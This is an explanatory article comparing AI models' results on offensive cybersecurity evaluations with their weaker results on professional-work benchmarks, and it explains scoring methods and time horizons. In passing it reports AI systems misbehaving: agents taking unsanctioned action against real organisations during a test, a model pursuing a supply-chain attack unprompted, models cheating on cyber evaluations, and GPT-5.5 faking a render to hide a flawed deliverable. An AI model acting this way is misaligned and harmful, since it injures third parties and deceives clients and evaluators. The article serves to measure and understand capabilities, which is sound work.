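# Why AI models can do better at hacking than at routine professional work

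## Offensive cybersecurity, professional work and how each is measured

Offensive cybersecurity means finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. Criminals and spies do it, and so do testers whom companies hire to break in before attackers can. The strongest AI models are now very good at it, but they do much worse at many ordinary paid tasks, such as drawing a floor plan or writing a report that an employer would accept without changes.

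A single model can show both halves of the contrast. GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model from OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, tried it on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that it succeeded in all 11 runs that went to completion. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects, the same model matched the human professional's work only 20.8% of the time. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, takes that figure from comparisons by the rival developer Anthropic, whose own Claude Fable 5.2 led with 41.3%. The research group Epoch AI also tried six models, Fable 5.2 among them, on tasks its staff do at work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good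 are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

This unevenness is usually called the "jagged frontier". The term comes from a 2023 Harvard Business School working paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues gave GPT-4 to management consultants. The frontier is the boundary between tasks a model does well and tasks it does badly. It is jagged because two tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides. The consultants did better with GPT-4 on tasks inside the frontier. On a business problem that the researchers chose because it lay outside, consultants with GPT-4 reached the right answer less often than those without it.

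Mollick still finds the word "jagged" useful, though its meaning has shifted. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post in Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, the gaps are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts. Fable 5.2 wrote Mollick a research paper with a clever design, but it ran to 182 pages because the model added an analysis after every round of criticism and never removed anything. It also built a course website on poetry that was accurate but, to Mollick, joyless, and it did not notice the problem by itself. These are one person's impressions of one model. They illustrate the gap, but measuring it requires tests, and tests of hacking and of office work differ in almost every respect.

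### Four kinds of offensive task

Vulnerability discovery is the search for a flaw that lets someone do what a system should forbid. Someone can discover a flaw without exploiting it. The work ends in a report of where the flaw is and how to reproduce it, which testers can check against flaws they already know. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test does this with 1,829 published vulnerabilities and counts how many a model finds again (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

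Exploitation is making use of the flaw. If a vending machine drops a free can when two buttons are pressed at just the right moment, someone who has discovered the fault can exploit it by pressing them to get the can. The output of exploitation is an exploit, a program or sequence of inputs that produces the forbidden effect. Observing that effect proves that the exploit works.

Reverse engineering means working out how a finished program behaves without its maker's plans. In One Useful Thing, Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. He knew of no public instructions. The model read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to colour each key and read the knob, and wrote six games. In security work, the goal is to explain what the program does or to find a secret hidden inside it.

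In a network intrusion, the intruder moves through connected machines, using what they find on each one to get into the next, until they control a chosen target. On Zero Energy, the goal was administrative control of the fictional company's research systems, and a model had to retrieve a stored credential from the administrator's account to prove it had succeeded. AISI gave the models this goal but did not tell them how to reach it, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

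AISI tests these skills at two scales. Its "narrow" suite consists of self-contained tasks, the longest of which would take a human expert 12 hours. Its cyber ranges are simulated networks on which a model has to complete many linked steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes one of them, "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps.

### Professional work

Professional work here means work that produces a deliverable an employer or client would pay for. It is finished when another person accepts it, and that person may want things that weren't in the instructions.

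Some professional tasks are small and fully specified. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives an example question from AA-AnalystAgent, a test of spreadsheet skills. The model has to use expenditure reports from California's Medicaid programme to calculate how much it spent on medical transport. There is one right figure, and a program can check it about as easily as it checks a password.

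The Remote Labor Index holds 240 projects, which 358 freelancers on Upwork supplied from their own past work. Each includes a written brief, the input files, the professional's deliverable, and a record of the hours and price, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The means are higher, at 28.9 hours and $632.60, because a few projects were very long. One project, described in The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, required the worker to produce a floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts and photorealistic pictures of a bathroom, using only a scanned land-registry plan, site photographs and some measurements.

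Even these projects are tidier than most jobs. Scale Labs excluded any that needed physical labour, long-term evaluation or direct contact with the client, and the model receives all of a project's files together. In an office, files are spread across shared folders and old emails, and some important information is known only to colleagues. Epoch built its tests from its own staff's tasks partly so that the model would have to gather the context itself, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch*.

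Offensive cybersecurity and professional work overlap, because security testing is a paid profession. A hired tester must write up the findings in a form the client can use. Capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges measure the break-in but not the write-up, which is the part of the job most like other professional work.

### Agents, scaffolds, token budgets and safeguards

In most of these tests the model works as an agent, repeatedly issuing a command or opening a web page, reading the result, and deciding what to do next. The software that supplies its tools, memory and standing instructions is called the scaffold. A test score always measures the model and scaffold together. The same model can do better with a better scaffold, so a low score may reflect poor tools.

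The token budget limits how long the loop can run by capping how many tokens the model may read and write in one attempt. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens on its narrow tasks and up to 100 million on its ranges, where it found that performance would probably keep rising with a larger budget. On Zero Energy, the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, used 73.1 million tokens over 15.4 hours and cost $168. Under the cap for narrow tasks, that run would have ended about a thirtieth of the way through.

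Safeguards are the filters and refusals that stop a released model from helping with dangerous requests. Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). When someone asks Fable for an exploit, a filter blocks the request and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

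Safeguards can distort a comparison between hacking and other work. After Anthropic added a new cybersecurity filter to an earlier model, Fable 5, the model scored 54.8% on the software engineering test APEX-SWE, roughly 10 points below its result at launch. The filter had also caught harmless coding and debugging requests. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that scores on professional-services tasks barely changed. Safeguards therefore lower technical scores but barely affect scores on office work, and a public model's cybersecurity score may be a poor measure of what the underlying model can do. AISI switched the safeguards off for Zero Energy.

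Testers also disagree about how to count a blocked request. Some mark it as a failure, some accept the older model's answer, and some exclude the question. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when the older model's answers counted, but fell significantly when refusals counted as failures. The leaderboard for Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments, scored Fable 5.2 on 113 of 122 tasks because a fallback model had stepped in on the other nine.

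### Three kinds of score

The simplest score is pass or fail. A capture-the-flag challenge hides a secret string where only a successful attack can reach it, and a program checks whether the model submitted the correct string. Grading requires no subjective judgment and costs almost nothing. But a run that fails at the last step scores the same as one that fails at the first, so AISI also counts how many of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones" a model completes.

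A rubric, or marking list, breaks a deliverable into criteria, such as a correct total, real sources and labels on the chart. Testers can turn the rubric into a grade in two ways, and the results can differ widely. The first is the share of criteria met. Hong and colleagues report that in October 2026 the leading models averaged 65% by this measure on Epoch's work tasks. The second is the all-criteria pass, which a deliverable earns only by meeting every criterion. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, uses a strict version of this, in which a material factual error such as an invented citation reduces the score to zero.

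This choice can change a model's score substantially. If a model meets each of 20 criteria 95% of the time, independently of the rest, it meets 95% of the criteria on average but all 20 only about 36% of the time (0.95^20). Real errors tend to cluster in the same bad deliverables, which raises the all-criteria pass rate, but that rate can never exceed the average share of criteria met. An average of 65% is therefore compatible with any all-criteria pass rate from zero to 65%.

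The third kind of score compares the AI's work with a professional's. On the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators view the AI's work beside a freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's, so a tie counts as a success and work that falls slightly short earns no credit.

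This kind of grading is slow and expensive, and so far AI judges have not been able to do it accurately. When the Center for AI Safety tried them, the automated score was almost three times too high for GPT-5.5 and about two and a half times too high for Opus 4.8. According to The Decoder, the Center's explanation is that a fair judge has to open and inspect each file in the right professional software, which is what AI agents do worst. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building whose actual 3D model was flawed, which a judge could only have discovered by opening the 3D model.

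### The time horizon

These scores, such as eleven runs out of eleven and 65% of a marking list, share no common scale. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, proposed human working time as the common unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

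To measure it, they assembled 170 tasks, nearly all to do with software, that ranged from one second to about 30 hours of human work. They timed skilled people on most of them and ran each model on the same tasks. Then they fitted a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. Because the logarithms are to base 2, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by e to the power β.

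Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6. Each doubling then divides the odds by about 1.8:

| Human time for the task | log₂ h − log₂ t | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 | 92% |
| 1 hour | 2 | 77% |
| 4 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | −1 | 35% |
| 16 hours | −2 | 23% |

An employer would rarely settle for one success in two, so testers often give an 80% horizon as well. It follows from the same formula. Setting the chance to 0.8 makes the exponential term equal to 0.25, and so β(log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal ln 4, or about 1.386. Rearranged, this gives

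log₂ t = log₂ h − ln 4 / β

With a slope of 0.6, ln 4 / β is 2.31 doublings, a factor of about 5, so a model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours has an 80% horizon of 48 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as their 50% horizons. A steeper slope narrows the gap. At 1.2, the same model would have an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 48 minutes. Two models with equal 50% horizons can therefore differ a good deal in the length of task they can complete reliably.

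A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, so a model with a 4-hour horizon may finish a 4-hour task in minutes. METR times people with relevant expertise and takes the geometric mean of their successful attempts so that one very slow worker does not dominate, as David Rein of METR explains in AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Two attempts of 1 hour and 4 hours count as 2 hours. The horizon also depends on who is timed. When METR gave real repairs on its own software to outside contractors, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If that ratio held across a whole set of tasks, a 4-hour horizon based on the contractors' times would be between 13 and 48 minutes based on the maintainers' times.

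AISI applies the method to hacking. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes, if it had 2.5 million tokens per task and the tasks resembled those in AISI's narrow test suite. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks in that suite and relied on experts' time estimates for the rest.

Estimating h also requires tasks on which the model succeeds only some of the time, and these are becoming scarce for strong models. Only six tasks in AISI's narrow suite take an expert 8 hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the Mythos line, solved all six on every attempt. AISI reports that without the token cap, success rates are so high that it cannot calculate a horizon at all.

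## What AI models achieve in offensive cybersecurity

AISI's short tasks no longer distinguish between the strongest models, so the best evidence about long attacks now comes from its cyber ranges. AISI began testing models' hacking ability in 2023 by questioning them in a chat window, and later moved on to capture-the-flag challenges. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, succeeded at them 73% of the time. But each challenge tests a single skill, while attacking a real company requires combining many skills over dozens of steps, which can take experts days or weeks.

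### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

"The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model begins with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from a first survey to full control. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network is an easy target in several ways. Its designers planted a route for the attacker to find, nobody defends it, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty.

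GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps with 10 million tokens. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with the same budget in February 2026, and 16 with the full 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every step.

Others soon followed, including Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anyone can download Kimi K3's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it in July 2026. The table combines AISI's results with those in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), all with up to 100 million tokens per run.

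| Model | Runs that finished | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Leading US models, July 2026 | up to 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten runs, three of which were perfect. The other seven averaged roughly 18 steps, so when the model failed, it had typically completed a little more than half of the steps.

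Ten runs are too few to rank models with similar scores. A model with a true success rate of 45% would finish three or fewer of ten runs about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often, so the difference between three and six could be luck. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 completed two of ten runs in AISI's first evaluation, but AISI later gave the count as three. No model had finished the range before April, and by July four publicly released models with private weights had done so, a change that is much harder to attribute to chance.

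The attempts are also cheap. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. However, GLM-5.2 reached only step 11 on average.

"Cooling Tower" is a shorter, seven-step range whose target is an industrial control system, a computer that runs physical equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete it. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range. A later version finished 3 of 10 attempts, the first completions by any model. AISI concluded that capability can jump between versions of a model that share a name, without a new release.

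In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some models may owe part of their scores on both ranges to weaknesses in the tests. Even a success without cheating on The Last Ones shows only that a model can take over a small, weakly defended network once it has access.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI increasingly sees these abilities as a by-product of general improvements in programming and in working without help, rather than mainly the result of training models to hack. If AISI is right, the question is why the same improvements have helped less with office work.

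### Zero Energy

The Last Ones could not show whether a model would succeed against a company that takes security seriously, so AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the American security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The most important change was that nobody planted a route to the target, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes.

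The fictional company runs its corporate, management and research systems as three separate administrative domains. Its administrators work from a dedicated machine, its internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software on individual computers looks for attacks. The model started with a connection to the network but no login credentials. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

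Two models solved the UK's hardest cyber test the first time AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs and lost one to an unrelated infrastructure fault. Its median time was 42.6 hours and its median cost was $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

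Twelve successes out of twelve are much stronger evidence of reliability than three or six out of ten. A model with a 78% success rate would have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding twelve times in a row, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range is probably above 78%. No model in the July assessment was as reliable on The Last Ones, even though that network is far easier.

Help Net Security reports that the models also worked in ways AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about how the company's services behaved, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools when existing ones failed. Their work drew on cryptography and operating system internals. This approach would have been less necessary on The Last Ones, where a model could succeed by finding the route the designers had left.

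A misconfigured router made the range easier than AISI intended. The model was supposed to break into the company's outer machines before it could reach the protected systems behind them, but the router let it reach those systems from the start. AISI, as quoted by Mathur, calls this "a position of assumed compromise", meaning that the test began as if an intruder had already got in. Zero Energy is therefore good evidence of what the Astra models can do inside a hardened network, but not of whether they could enter one.

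The remaining part was still difficult. GPT-5.6 Sol could not do it, even though it presumably had the same head start. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and to test models from both outside and inside the network.

Other conditions also favoured the attacker. The machines' security updates dated from before September 2026, and AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections because they did not work well in the simulation. More importantly, no security team was watching. The median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would have given a competent team time to notice the intrusion and stop it. AISI also required only control of one part of the network, whereas a criminal would usually have to do something more with that control, such as copying data out unnoticed.

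The simulation was also unrealistic in ways that may have made it harder. It had no real users and none of the old, neglected machines that give intruders easier ways into a working company's network. It was also small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, while most organisations now rely partly on cloud services. It is unclear whether that difference made the simulation easier or harder. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

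AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). A better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve them. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which could differ from how well they perform alone. A novice who does not know what to ask for could get limited help from a model that is excellent on its own, while an expert could find a model very useful even if it fails alone.

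Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. He does not take the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. His conclusion seems about right, since it concerns the country's weaker networks and so needs much less evidence than a claim about the strongest.

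OpenAI classifies both Astra models as having "Critical" cyber capability, and AISI found that its own results support this. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy resembles the attack in the second criterion but doesn't test the first, which concerns real systems.

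Outside testers found a similar jump between the two generations. Irregular, a company that tests what AI models can do in security, ran GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to plan a complete attack and recover when parts of it fail. The average success rate was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra also solved 20 of 22 shorter challenges at least once, a generous standard because it ignores failed attempts.

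There is less evidence about how models perform on long intrusions into real organisations. The Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry all suffered AI-assisted attacks in late 2026, but an attack can be AI-assisted even when a person does most of the work. During a routine AISI test, agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI later investigated why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which is an attack through software or suppliers that the target relies on. The incident shows that a model can try such an attack unprompted, but not how often such attacks succeed.

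### Building an exploit for a known flaw

A cyber range tests many skills together, so a high score does not show which of them a model is good at. The joint assessment by AISI and CAISI isolated one skill, building exploits, by using ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. The test contains 41 post-2023 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a description of each flaw and has to build an exploit for it, so it does not have to find the flaw itself.

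ExploitBench gives models credit for partial progress. The lowest level is reaching the faulty code and crashing the program, and the highest is making the browser run any code the attacker chooses, which lets the attacker take over the target.

The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, while Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The gap was starker for full control, which the leading models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws and Kimi K3 reached on none. A model can thus earn about a third of the available credit without ever achieving the outcome an attacker most wants, and even the leading models, despite their 76.2% average, achieved it on slightly less than half of the flaws.

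Kimi K3 built no complete browser exploit, but it took over the whole of The Last Ones in one run out of ten and got past the halfway point on average. Getting through a weakly defended network and exploiting a carefully built browser are evidently different abilities, so a model can be good at one without being good at the other. The first depends more on patience and on using whatever the model finds in the network, and the second on very precise reasoning about how one program handles its memory.

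The institutes switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks. The comparison was still not entirely even, because the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited the institutes to a selection of their tests. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability came from ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than the others. Kimi K3's failure to reach full control on any of the 41 flaws does not depend on that estimate.

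The July figures were out of date by September. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench by then. That is about the strongest evidence a test can give that a model can exploit known browser flaws, but it also means ExploitBench can no longer measure further progress among the best models.

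The test is narrow, though. All its flaws come from a single program, and people had already found them. A model's training data may include information about published flaws. The program has also already been shown to contain something to exploit, while an attacker or defender looking at new software can't be sure that it does.

### Finding unknown flaws in real software

A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about and so have not fixed. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it reported that the model had found thousands of zero-days, some of them decades old. Instead of releasing the model to the public, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, which gives participating technology companies access so that they can find and fix flaws in their own products, as described in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best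 Practices After Mythos Test*.

The age of some of these flaws is more informative than their number. If a flaw has survived for decades in software that people use and inspect, many human reviewers and automated tools have missed it. The total is harder to interpret because it depends on how much software the model searched and how much Anthropic spent on the search, and it may count trivial flaws alongside disastrous ones. It also leaves out the false alarms that someone had to sort through. A maintainer has far more work to do when fifty real flaws are buried in a thousand reports than when only those fifty are reported.

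A success rate avoids some of these problems, but it is difficult to calculate. Testers can count the flaws a model misses when they use known flaws, as Anthropic does in CVE Rediscovery, but nobody has a complete list of unknown ones. Irregular's FrontierCyber test avoids this difficulty by measuring whether the model achieves a fixed objective against a real product. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* explains that each target keeps the defences it has in normal use, and that every run starts from the same configuration. Each success means that the model compromised a current, commonly used system. Irregular estimates the difficulty of each challenge in advance and reports the result from whichever scaffold worked best.

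| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The improvement from one model to the next is large, and GPT-6 Astra's success rates are high for attacks on products that people use. But it failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all of the elite ones. The perfect scores on Zero Energy and ExploitBench give too favorable an impression on their own, because a model can exploit every browser flaw in a published collection and still fail when it has to find its own way into a different product.

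GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on easy, medium and hard challenges. GPT-6 Astra did slightly better on hard challenges than on medium ones, though that difference may be due to chance. Even so, Irregular's advance estimates of difficulty were a poor guide to how well these models would do. The models' abilities are uneven within hacking, as well as between hacking and office work.

Other developers also report finding flaws with AI. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could discover exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems without help, according to Gooding. *3 lessons from frontier AI vulnerability research* (Kim, 2026) describes how Microsoft's FORGE Lab has extended its AI-assisted search for flaws from Windows to the Linux kernel. AISI also says that defenders report significant advances in finding flaws with recent models. These companies sell AI or security products and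 have an interest in reporting success, but Irregular's results against live defences are consistent with these reports.

There is therefore good evidence that the best models can find serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software. It is much less certain how often they would find them in any given product, and what share of their reports would be false alarms.

### Reverse engineering

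The evidence is weaker for reverse engineering than for the other three skills. The most striking result comes from a single task in AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5. The model solved it in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, while AISI estimated that a human expert could spend about 12 hours on it, some 70 times as long. One task doesn't show how often the model would succeed on others, and this one may have suited the model unusually well, since people tend to report the most dramatic example.

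Scores on the larger tests do not show how well models reverse engineer software, because they combine reverse engineering with other skills. For instance, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on AISI's hardest set of capture-the-flag challenges in the same evaluation, but it could have reached that average while doing better on some kinds of challenge than others. ExploitBench does not test reverse engineering either, since V8's source code is public.

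Zero Energy provides some indirect support. The Astra models had to learn how unfamiliar services behaved by experimenting on them, which is close to what a reverse engineer does. But AISI scored the runs on whether the models gained control of the research systems, and a model can understand just enough of a program to break it while being wrong about the rest.

People who reverse engineer malware for a living usually have to understand the whole program, because the client wants to know everything it can do. Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* describes a test closer to that job. The model receives a program and a standard analysis tool, and works without internet access. It has to label the program's functions and data throughout, and recover any components hidden inside. The model can move on to explaining how the program runs only after a reviewer approves this annotated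 version, and it must tie every claim to a specific place in the code so that someone else can check it. This makes it harder to pass with a plausible report built on guesses, but grading takes much more work than checking for a flag. A fast solution to one AISI task doesn't show that a model would pass a test of this kind.

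## What AI models achieve in professional work

GPT-5.5 does very well on one test of professional work and very badly on another. On GDPval, an OpenAI test with tasks from 44 occupations, it won or tied against human experts 84.9% of the time, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. On the Remote Labor Index, it matched the freelancer on 6.3% of projects. Both tests compare the AI's work with a professional's and count a tie as a success, so the gap must come from the kind of work, how the testers ran the model, or how the judges reached their verdicts.

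### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers 240 projects in 23 of the 64 categories of work on the freelance site Upwork. The largest fields include video, 3D modelling, graphic design, game development, audio and architecture.

The Index covers many fields, but the ones it omits affect what its scores mean. The researchers left out desktop applications because judges could not open them in a web-based viewer, and most legal work because it contains personal information. They also left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects, so the scores exclude some of the work that models do best.

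Three people judged each deliverable separately, and the majority decided. They spent 11.4 minutes on average on each comparison. If the freelancer had left out something minor, the AI could leave it out too. The researchers first tried detailed grading checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards. The judges knew which version came from the AI, which may have made them harsher.

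The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but nearly all the AI work failed, so agreement would have been high even by chance. Two judges who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. The researchers' own checks are better evidence that the marking was accurate. They re-examined every success and re-marked a random sample of 50 projects, finding none that the judges had wrongly failed. A sample of 50 is too small to rule out a wrongful failure rate of up to 5.8%, so the true scores in 2025 could have been several points higher.

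In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of 240 projects, or 2.5%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each succeeded on five, GPT-5 on four and Gemini 2.5 Pro on two. The projects Manus completed were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total.

Many of the failures were crude. Across roughly 400 evaluations, the judges found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupt or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8% (a deliverable could have several faults). Some videos ran for 8 seconds when the client wanted 8 minutes, and a house might look different from one view to the next. The models succeeded at some creative work, including sound effects for a retro video game, a vocal track separated from its accompaniment, Halloween advertisements and an interactive data chart. Mazeika and colleagues trace many of the failures to agents that could not check their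 own output, especially when checking meant looking at a building from several sides or playing a game.

### A ring and a bathroom

By mid-2026 the faults were subtler. In one project, a client wanted an existing engagement ring redesigned with a marquise-cut stone (a pointed oval) in place of the rectangular one. The freelancer had to work from a photograph and a table of specifications, and deliver a 3D model and photorealistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5 produced a far better ring than earlier models had. But the prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, were simple and rounded, and the Center for AI Safety judged the design unprofessional. Anyone buying an engagement ring would expect well-made prongs, even if the brief didn't mention them.

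The floor-plan project in which GPT-5.5 faked its picture of the bathroom called for three bathroom designs, with at least three views of each, and six furniture layouts for the apartment. For the chosen layout, the client also wanted separate plans for lighting, electrical equipment, floor finishes and the toilet. The furniture plans had to be in feet and inches, although the source plan was metric, and all the files had to be consistent with each other.

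GPT-5.5's shortcut did the most damage on that last requirement. Its 3D model of the bathroom was misshapen and had no surface textures, so it did not match the attractive picture from the image generator. A client could not have used the model to change the design. Fable 5 drew a more accurate plan and built a more detailed 3D model. Even so, the Center says that none of the three Fable 5 deliverables it published (the ring, this apartment and an animated advertisement for a tree-care company) would pass as finished work.

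### How much of the rise to credit to the models

In the mid-2026 results, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 15 projects, Opus 4.8 on 20 (8.3%) and Fable 5 on about 38 (15.8%). The Decoder had earlier reported 16.1% for Fable 5, but that figure covered only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluation finished. Scale Labs' leaderboard lists no model newer than Fable 5. The later scores, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.3% for Fable 5.2, come from Anthropic's own comparisons, which may have used a different setup.

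The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% took less than a year. It reflects both progress in the models and the much better working conditions the Center gave the newer ones.

| | October 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | A general command-line or computer-use scaffold, or the product's own | Claude Code or Codex CLI, with computer use added |
| Time limit | 1 hour by default with computer use | 24 hours |
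| Spending cap per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Software | Command-line tools and generators for images, speech and video, or a basic desktop | A Linux desktop with over 30 professional applications |
| Outside review | None | A critic agent |

Computer use lets an agent operate a desktop as a person would, by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. It had done little for older models. GPT-5 succeeded on four projects when it worked from the command line and on two when it could operate a desktop. The higher spending cap probably did little by itself either. The 2025 agents spent an average of $2.34 per project, and all of them stopped before reaching $30 because they treated the work as finished.

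The critic agent addresses that problem. It opens the files, compares them with the brief and lists faults as a demanding client might. The first agent then revises the work, and the two repeat this until the critic finds no more faults or the money runs out. The Center found that the critic improved the results and that larger budgets then led to better work, because a longer time limit and a higher spending cap help only if something keeps the agent working.

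The Center did not report any older model's score in the new setup, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the models. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is easier to interpret because both are Anthropic models and both ran in Claude Code with a critic. Fable 5 succeeded on almost twice as many projects, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Its spending cap was three times as high, but its tokens also cost more. Most of the difference probably came from the model. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 differed by only five projects, which could easily be luck.

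### A judge that was right about the order and wrong about the level

Better AI work also made the Index more expensive to score, which is why the Center built the AI judge that proved far too generous. The judge opened both deliverables in real applications. The Center set its pass threshold using four earlier models, whose combined success rate according to humans was 3.3%. On those models the judge passed about 3%. The Center then applied it to two newer models:

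| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

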